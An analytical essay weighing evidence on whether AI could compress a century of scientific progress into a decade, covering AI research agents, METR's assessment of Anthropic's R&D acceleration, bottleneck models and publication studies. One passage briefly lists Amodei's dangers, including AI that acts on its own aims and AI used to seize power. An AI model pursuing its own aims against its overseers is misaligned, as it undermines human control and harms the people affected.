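A trial that gave AI to randomly chosen professional scientists and counted their discoveries would be far more informative. For about six months, economists thought they had one. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described 1,018 scientists in the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given teams an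 AI tool for designing materials at different, randomly chosen times.

According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and the company developed 17 per cent more new product prototypes. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both at MIT, praised the work, and *Nature* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on it.

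In January 2025, a computer scientist raised doubts about the study with Acemoglu and Autor, who passed them on to MIT. After an internal review, MIT announced in May that it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be removed from the preprint site. Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university by then. MIT cited student privacy and didn't publish the details of its review, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong.

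No journal had published the paper, but MIT's economics department said that people writing about AI and science were already discussing it extensively. Later articles or forecasts may therefore still depend on it without saying so, perhaps by citing another work that used its figures. Readers should disregard any claim that AI helps scientists discover 44 per cent more materials.

This episode also shows how much people wanted a clear answer. The study had a large sample, a randomised design and measures of real inventions, and its results were impressive but believable. Even if the results had been true, a 44 per cent increase would have been far below the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

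### Agents that do the research themselves

An AI that can take over a whole project is closer to what MacAskill, Moorhouse and Amodei have in mind. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One was about the personalities that language models can take on, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's usual data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

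The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed faults in the machines they had rented and produced finished papers. Nine out of eleven of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

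But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had started with ideas similar to the ones the human researchers first tried, but they dropped those ideas after small tests that weren't good enough to rule them out. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

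The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The AI reviewers found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and didn't change their approach. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the reviews, because a system that can recognise good research could help train one to do it. But both papers were bad, so they couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers were recognising quality or would have rejected any paper.

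Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and had co-authored the study. That could have made them harsher, but it doesn't explain why both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, or why one based a sweeping negative conclusion on a few failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in almost all the same ways. They planned to try again with the newer Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may well do better.

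How much these failures matter depends on how much research is open-ended. Some AI research aims to improve a score that a computer can calculate, and agents have already beaten people at some of these tasks, such as making a small language model train faster. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies comes from work of that kind. If most of it does, AI could speed up AI research a great deal without being good at choosing questions. Poor judgement would be a bigger handicap in a field where researchers first have to work out what would count as an answer.

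A few AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Another company, Intology, reported that a major language-processing conference had accepted a paper by its Zochi system, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. NeurIPS has twice had separate committees review the same submissions, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

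FutureHouse, a non-profit AI laboratory, has made the far bolder claim that its system Kosmos can do six months of research in a day, which would make it about 180 times as fast as a scientist. According to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the claim rests on estimates from early users. But those users were estimating how long the work would have taken them, and the developers in METR's study made a similar judgement badly even about work they had just done. Some of the six months might also be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, as with AlphaFold's protein structures.

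Robin, an earlier FutureHouse system, produced a result that is easier to assess. It proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, and scientists tested its ideas in the laboratory. A commenter on Blekhman's essay says the scientists replaced Robin's suggested cells and materials with ones that were quicker to get. The commenter also suggests testing such systems by trying a few lower-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones. If the top-ranked candidates don't succeed more often, the ranking isn't saving the laboratory any experiments.

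### What AI companies measure about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have much more data about their own researchers than any outside study does. Their figures have risen very quickly, but the companies chose what to measure, collected the data and decided what to publish.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
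| Share of Anthropic's research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| How much more productive Anthropic staff say AI makes them | About 6 times (mid-2026) | About 12 times (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete on their own | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours that agents complete on their own | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

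The first two rows, reported by Chan and colleagues, show who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If AI does 26 per cent of the work, people could be free to do a third more of everything else, or AI could be doing extra work that people would have skipped. Anthropic calls the 26 per cent figure its R&D Automation Index and used its own models to make the ratings behind it.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. *Research acceleration*, a later OpenAI update, shows how much direction the system still needs. By October, agents working alone failed at 54 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 65 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training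 runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its staff would get as much done as the full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The estimate still rests on opinion, but the question made researchers consider a trade-off.

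Anthropic's 12-fold figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack chat system. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its wording and its lack of detail.

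METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best available evidence about a leading AI company, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The rate of improvement on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9-fold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the speedup wasn't caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training.

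Anthropic's own estimates had been lower than METR's. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher partly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

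METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have worked at 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. AI would therefore be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, in a field where researchers don't have to grow cells or recruit patients.

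METR noted that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

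Zvi, a blogger who has long expected rapid progress, argues that extending the trend would bring fully self-improving AI in less than a year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times. One year of faster growth at one company is little to extrapolate from. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI was still contributing mainly as an assistant, so the trend is weak evidence of what would happen once AI could work alone.

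### From one task to a whole project

A person who finishes one task sooner may wait longer for the next step. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this in records of 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output rose by less. After firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review each piece of code, left more comments and sent more of it back for changes.

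Science has many more steps that AI doesn't speed up. Blekhman points out that biologists often wait 12 to 18 months for a grant and many months for approvals, and may need to breed mice for months before an experiment can start. Under Amdahl's law, if reading papers and coming up with hypotheses takes 5 per cent of a project, AI that does it 100 times faster cuts a 100-week project to about 95 weeks.

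He also gives the example of Capable, a San Francisco start-up that sped up the other steps. It says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data within 24 hours. To do so, it built its own animal facility, got its experimental protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI.

Researchers can also respond to a faster task by doing more of it. A programmer who can test an idea in an hour instead of a day may test ten times as many ideas and need less skill at picking them. Thomas Kwa modelled this in a note that METR (2026) published, though some of his colleagues there disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If a researcher used to spend a share *s* of their time on coding, and AI makes coding *g* times faster, their overall output rises by a factor of

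U = [s × g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) measures how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results. When σ is close to 0, the researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In his model of bottlenecks, Jones estimates that θ is −1 for the typical scientific field, which is equivalent to a σ of 0.5. The table shows what happens if AI makes coding ten times faster.

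| σ | Gain if coding took a fifth of the researcher's time | Gain if coding took half |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 2.8 times | 5.5 times |

A tenfold gain in coding therefore makes the researcher anywhere from 1.2 to 5.5 times as productive, depending on σ, and nobody knows the right value of σ for AI research. If σ is 0.5, even infinitely fast coding would make a researcher who spent a fifth of their time on it only about 1.6 times as productive.

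## Whether faster scientists make science faster

Even if AI makes each scientist more productive, science as a whole may gain less. Scientists may crowd into the same topics, write more papers than anyone has time to read, or wait for grants and reviews that AI doesn't speed up. Several studies have looked for such effects in the publication record.

### More papers, narrower topics

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent. Most of this AI is older than chatbots, and much of it sorts data or finds patterns in images.

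Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to become the leader of a research project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

These gaps don't measure the effect of AI. Hao and colleagues count anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one. Suppose AI made no difference to productivity and 0.75 per cent of papers used it at random. A scientist with 30 papers would have a 20 per cent chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 2 per cent for a scientist with three. AI users would then look far more productive than everyone else. The gaps remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish cause and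 effect. The estimates have also changed a lot. *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators from the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, cites an earlier version of the study, which found that AI users published only 67 per cent more papers.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics using a model that places each paper at a point in space, with papers on similar subjects close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less of this space than samples of other papers. AI research seems to concentrate on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference.

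Hao and colleagues say that AI "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study, but their figure of 4.63 per cent comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so it can hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that much. The result is more useful as a warning that science could narrow if most research came to resemble the AI papers.

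They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They take this as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which scientists work on the same popular problems without engaging with each other. But the difference could also arise if scientists in unrelated areas were using the same tool. Biologists who study very different proteins may all cite AlphaFold and have no reason to cite one another.

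AlphaFold also provides some of the best evidence that AI can broaden research. In July 2021, biologists gained access to predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with known structures. This fits the finding that AI research follows data, because AlphaFold supplied data on neglected proteins. But they have so far found no evidence that early drug development has turned to these proteins.

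Studies also disagree about whether research done with AI is more novel. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel, while *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) concludes from 39 million papers in medicine and social science that AI makes knowledge "less divergent".

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to test whether trends in science as a whole changed after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The variety of topics stayed about the same in mathematics and physics. In computer science it had been falling steadily since 2015, and the fall slowed slightly after 2021. In biology and medicine it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but most of that decline disappeared once the researchers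 removed standard phrases about things like licences and data sharing. These results make a sudden collapse in variety unlikely, but they cover only three years after ChatGPT's release and don't measure what scientists discovered.

### What happened when scientists wrote with AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts and identified the words it tends to use. They then measured how authors' output changed after their first AI-assisted abstract, compared with similar authors who had none.

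Output rose 36 per cent in an archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, 53 per cent in one for biology, and 60 per cent in one for social science, law and the humanities. The increase was largest, up to 89 per cent, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that much of the benefit came from easier writing in English.

However, this study has much the same problem as Hao and colleagues' study. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), authors whose output is already rising are more likely to trigger the detector. It describes simulations and placebo tests that produced similar increases even when language models had no effect. Language models may well have helped, but Kusumegi and colleagues' study can't show by how much, and they acknowledge that they haven't established cause and effect.

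They also examined whether complex writing, with long words and sentences, was a sign of good research. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

This suggests that polished prose is no longer a useful sign of quality, so reviewers have to read more carefully just as they have more to read. It doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers were worse on average. The measure of quality is also rough, because it counts a paper from 2023 or 2024 as unsuccessful if no journal or conference had published it by June 2024, and good papers often take longer than that.

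The study found little evidence that language models send everyone to the same famous papers. Authors who adopted them were 12 per cent more likely to cite books, and the papers they cited were slightly newer and no more famous than before.

### Code and finished software

It is hard to tell how much scientific progress an increase in papers produces. Software is easier to study because researchers can count both the code people write and the programs they release.

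*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

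| What they counted | Output with AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute much of the difference to work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Not all of the difference is waste, because a longer program isn't necessarily better.

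They also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps came out in most of them after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people hadn't yet found the good ones.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and later human work is 0.25. In Jones's model of bottlenecks, this corresponds to a θ of −3, lower than the −1 he uses for a typical scientific field. If θ were also −3 for research, AI would have to do about 82 per cent of research tasks to make a tenfold speed-up possible, instead of 68 per cent. For a century of progress in a decade, it would have to do about 95 per cent, instead of 86. But software developers and scientists face different bottlenecks, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

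### The production-progress paradox

In July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* that science already has a similar problem, which they call the "production-progress paradox".

The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. Research spending by the seven largest funders, which include the United States and China, quadrupled between 2000 and 2021.

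Next, they argue that progress has stayed constant or slowed. Besides the decline in disruptive papers and Bloom's work on research productivity, they cite a survey in which scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to be about as important as those from the 1980s. They also cite an analysis of how long discoveries take to win the prize. About 90 per cent of the papers behind the 1970 prizes were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only 50 per cent were.

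The Nobel evidence is ambiguous. The survey compares the best discoveries of each period, so it can't show whether the number of very good ones has grown. Longer waits for the prize could mean that major discoveries have become rarer, or that scientists are making them faster than the committees can reward them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the slowdown is clear relative to the number of papers and researchers, but less clear in absolute terms.

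The most important premise is that producing too many papers slows progress. Scientists can read only a limited number of papers a year, so as the total grows, they tend to stick to well-known work, and unusual ideas are less likely to be noticed. Universities also judge researchers partly by how much they publish, so a safe project that will yield several papers is better for a career than a risky one that might yield a single breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that biomedical scientists focused too heavily on molecules already considered important.

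AI makes papers easier to produce, but it doesn't give people more time to read them or give universities a better way to judge them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to widen the gap between the number of papers produced and the progress science makes. They compare using AI this way to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

But progress can speed up even as the gap widens. If AI increased the number of papers tenfold and doubled the rate of progress, the gap would be five times wider, but science would be twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse already expect progress to rise by much less than research effort. For extra effort to slow science, λ in their equation would have to be negative, meaning each additional researcher did more harm than good. That could happen in an overcrowded field, but the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor cite doesn't establish it for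 science as a whole.

### How AI could make research worse

Their other arguments don't depend on there being too many papers. One is that AI introduces errors. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in the use of machine learning affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A common mistake is to include test data in a model's training data, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Another review of more than 400 papers on using AI to diagnose COVID-19 found that none had produced a tool useful to doctors.

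Mistakes like these can waste the time of everyone who builds on them, and they can be hard to find because reviewers rarely check the code. Of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors promised to share their data and code, 93 per cent didn't do so. The 600 papers show that the problem is widespread, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is because they aren't a random sample of all research that uses AI.

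AI could also keep scientists using a bad theory by making its predictions accurate. Astronomers who believed that the planets and the Sun went round the Earth kept their predictions accurate by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' orbits. The theory that put the Sun at the centre was not much more accurate at first, but it was far simpler. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a recent experiment in which an AI model trained on 10 million orbits predicted new ones very well without learning the law of gravity. Scientists who cared only about accurate predictions might have little reason to look for a better theory. How often this happens is unknown. AI models can also draw attention to patterns that scientists then try to explain.

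Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that solving problems too quickly could drive people out of a field. The mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but his write-ups were hard for others to follow. Students stopped entering the field, although Thurston thought plenty of interesting problems remained. An AI that solved all of a field's famous problems could have the same effect, unless it also explained its results or could carry on the work itself.

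### Waiting for volunteers and reviewers

Blekhman expects little acceleration in biomedicine because it involves waits that AI doesn't shorten. Researchers wait for grants and approvals, and they may need years to recruit enough volunteers for a study, particularly if they need people with rare characteristics. Journals can take months to find reviewers, and revisions can take years. Training a new scientist also takes years.

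AI could make some of these waits longer. Suppose a field's reviewers can handle 100 manuscripts a month, and submissions rise from 100 to 136 a month, a 36% increase like the one Kusumegi and colleagues found for physics and mathematics. The backlog would grow by 36 manuscripts a month, and the wait for a review would lengthen by about 11 days every month until editors rejected more papers without review or found more reviewers.

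Grant applications have a similar problem. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) cites an estimate that American scientists spend about 45 per cent of their time on administration. If AI did all of it, they would have 1.8 times as much time for science. But if they used AI to write twice as many applications and funders had no more money, each application would be half as likely to succeed.

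Long waits slow science less than their length suggests, because a scientist can work on one project while waiting for another. They matter most when each step depends on the last. If every step needed a new grant that took 18 months to arrive, only six steps would fit into a decade, even if the research itself took no time. Most steps don't need a new grant, and companies can pay for research without applying for one, but they still have to spend time recruiting volunteers.

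Blekhman doesn't think these limits are permanent. He compares AI to computers, which firms bought in large numbers during the 1980s without much gain in productivity. The gains came in the late 1990s, after firms had changed how they worked. He expects AI to transform science eventually, if funders, universities and journals also change.

### Would better AI escape these problems?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about AI like the language models of July 2025, while the people who predict a century of progress mean very different future systems. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the studies above.

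Such AI would probably make some of the problems less serious. People can't read every paper in their field, but millions of AI researchers could, and they wouldn't need to publish to get a job. Other problems could remain. If people still decided which experiments to fund, they would have to choose among far more proposals. And if the AI researchers were copies of one model with the same tastes, they might crowd into the same topics even more than people do.

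Better AI could also reverse the narrowing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills in gaps between things that scientists already know. When AI is only moderately capable, it encourages scientists to do incremental work in familiar areas, but once it is capable enough, they take on more novel research. This shift can slow economic growth in the models because it spreads knowledge more thinly. The models show that today's narrowing may not last, but they can't be used to predict when it would end.

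### Are the problems getting harder?

Another reply is that progress per paper has fallen because the remaining problems are harder. Narayanan and Kapoor think this only partly explains the slowdown, because scientists keep opening new fields that have easy discoveries of their own. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy, which include new fields, are evidence against that argument.

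Scientists may also have more to learn before they can contribute. According to One Useful Thing's *And the great gears begin to turn*, half of all pioneering contributions now come from scientists over 40, whereas breakthroughs used to come from younger people. AI might help, because it can absorb a large literature much faster than a student.

The claim about AI depends heavily on which explanation is right. A huge increase in research effort should still speed science up if problems are getting harder, but it might achieve little if the cause is too many papers. It is hard to tell from the publication record which explanation is right, because the fields with the most papers are often also the ones where scientists have already solved the easier problems. An experiment would be more informative. For example, a funder could judge some randomly chosen applicants on only their three best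 papers and see whether they went on to try riskier work than the other applicants.

### AI as a checker

AI may also help find the errors it causes. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use AI to look for mistakes in published papers. They have also developed tests of whether AI agents can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data.

*AI-Augmented Peer Review and Scientific Productivity* (2026) cites research that found AI tools were good at detecting statistical errors, but people were still needed to judge whether a result was new or important. Journals could test error detection now by planting known errors in manuscripts and counting how many the AI finds and how many false alarms it raises. Judging novelty and importance is harder to test, because it can take decades to learn which papers mattered. An AI that caught every statistical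 error would spare scientists a lot of wasted work, but they would still have to decide which correct papers were worth reading.

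## How hopeful and alarmed arguments use the phrase

"A century in a decade" is a forecast about speed, and writers must add other claims to make it a reason for hope or alarm. A hopeful writer has to add that discoveries will benefit people soon after researchers make them. An alarmed writer has to add that human decisions won't speed up as much as technology does, and that some of the resulting mistakes will be hard to undo. These claims are compatible, and some writers accept all of them.

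### Benefits that arrive with the discoveries

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei makes the hopeful argument most confidently for medicine. He accepts that regulation and misplaced fears have held back technologies that work well, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight. But he thinks medicine has an unusually good record, because people generally use a new drug once it exists, even if developing it was cumbersome.

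Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75, so he considers another doubling, to 150, "on trend" for the compressed twenty-first century. He admits that this would require different methods, because the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood. The trend is therefore a poor guide, since saving a child from diphtheria adds decades to one life without slowing anyone's ageing. His other evidence, which includes drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, is more relevant but doesn't show anything close to a doubling.

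The trend supports Amodei's forecast better for cancer, where he notes that death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. If that continued for 50 to 100 years, they would fall by 64 to 87 per cent, which would fit his prediction that most cancer will disappear. However, he also thinks a reduction of 95 per cent or more is possible, which would take nearly 150 years at 2 per cent a year. He expects a similar fall in the number of people who get cancer, but fewer deaths don't necessarily mean fewer cases.

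Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He expects AI to make the discoveries in the same period, so a vaccine invented in the eighth year would have at most two years to reach everyone. He is less confident about economic growth than about inventing technology, and he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace.

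### Slogans, targets and a president's forecast

Short versions of the claim tend to leave out who benefits and when. OpenAI's slogan of 25 years of science in five implies a fivefold speed-up, but the slogan alone doesn't define a year of science.

The Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to American science, aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. This target is far more modest than a century of progress in a decade. If productivity rose steadily to twice its starting level and the number of researchers stayed the same, the decade would produce about as much research as 14 years at the old rate.

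Politicians used similar language before the recent arguments for a century of progress in a decade appeared. In 2023, President Biden said that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last 50 "and maybe even beyond that", largely because of AI. His forecast implied that technological change would be at least five times faster, starting immediately rather than once AI could replace researchers.

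The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published a rebuttal that October. ITIF's *Biden Prediction of More Technological Progress in the Next 10 Years* names one innovation for each year from 1973 to 2023 and concludes that matching them in a decade is impossible. The list records how much happened in 50 years, which doesn't establish how quickly it could have happened. Its length also depends on how finely one divides a technology. The World Wide Web gets one entry, as do foldable smartphones, and at least six of the 51 entries are stages in the history of the mobile phone.

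ITIF also argues that innovation gets harder because earlier inventors have made the basic breakthroughs and newer technologies are more complex. The first digital camera, built in 1975, was simple compared with the camera in a modern phone. The argument is a reasonable objection to a forecast that doesn't explain where the extra progress would come from, but it doesn't address the possibility that a vast increase in research effort would make up for the difficulty.

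ITIF's practical worry was that politicians who believe rapid innovation will happen by itself may do less to support it. The same forecast can therefore lead to a third conclusion, that research needs less help, which neither Amodei nor MacAskill and Moorhouse would draw.

### The last century at ten times the speed

To show why rapid progress could be dangerous, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Pilots make the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. As the European empires break up, 30 countries become independent within a year.

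The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to persuade his captain, who wrongly believes that war has begun, not to fire a nuclear torpedo.

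Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations and later wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade six days after he learned about the missiles. If events had moved ten times as fast, he would have had about 14 hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if technology advances ten times faster, people can't think, learn or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. They call this *asymmetric acceleration*. If thought and politics also ran ten times faster, the same events would happen sooner and history would take the same course. Speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it, so they offer a second thought experiment, in which the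 century's technology arrives at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

The second thought experiment fits their argument better than the first. The missile crisis lasts 31 hours only if politics speeds up along with technology. If technology alone went ten times faster, a similar dispute might still take 13 days, while weapons technology advanced by 130 days' worth of progress. A four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of progress, and a treaty that took a decade to negotiate might cover weapons that were a century out of date.

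Technology can also shorten a crisis directly. A long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, whereas a bomber takes hours, so leaders have less time to check whether an attack is real. But this depends on the weapon, and scientific progress that is ten times faster doesn't automatically cut the time for every decision to a tenth.

The replay has more than one nuclear close call a year only because it fits the same number into a tenth of the time. Suppose there were 12 close calls, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a war. The total chance of war would be about 11 per cent at either speed. If rushed decisions doubled that risk for each close call, the total would rise to about 22 per cent. The alarming conclusion depends on how much worse people's decisions become when they are rushed. Robert Kennedy's judgement is relevant evidence, but it is one participant's view of a single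 crisis.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an accelerated decade to bring large benefits, and they don't claim it would be worse than ordinary progress. They think AI advisers might significantly improve decisions, but argue that human thought and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly people could make good ones. This matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as who controls the most powerful AI. People can correct other mistakes later, although they might have to live with them through years of rapid change.

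### Amodei on both sides

In January 2026, Amodei used the idea of a compressed century in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about AI's dangers. He writes that the world will probably get a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade" and that this will be "hugely positive", but that the problems it causes "may come at us fast". He had already warned about catastrophic risks for years, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

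That wording is broader than his 2024 forecast, which covered biology, medicine and neuroscience. In the earlier essay he also hoped for rapid economic growth, but was less sure of it. In the passage from the new essay, he puts the phrase in quotation marks as if he had already made the wider claim, but he doesn't argue for it.

Some of the same advances appear in both essays, first as benefits and then as risks. In 2024, Amodei hoped that people would live much longer and gain control over their own biology. In 2026, he still hoped for this, but worried that efforts to make people more intelligent might also make them less stable or more eager for power. In 2024, he thought copying a human mind into software would probably take longer than the accelerated decade. In 2026, he listed such copies among the future technologies whose risks troubled him.

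Most of Amodei's alarm does not depend on AI producing a century of scientific progress in a decade. His other four dangers are AI that acts on its own aims, individuals who use AI to cause destruction, governments or companies that use it to seize power, and economic disruption. Any of these could happen even if slow experiments held back most of science. But he does rely on AI being faster than people. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million AI geniuses that can take ten mental actions in the time a person takes one.

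In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly compares political institutions to Treebeard, a sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Like the missile crisis comparison, the image makes the difference in speed easy to grasp but doesn't measure it.

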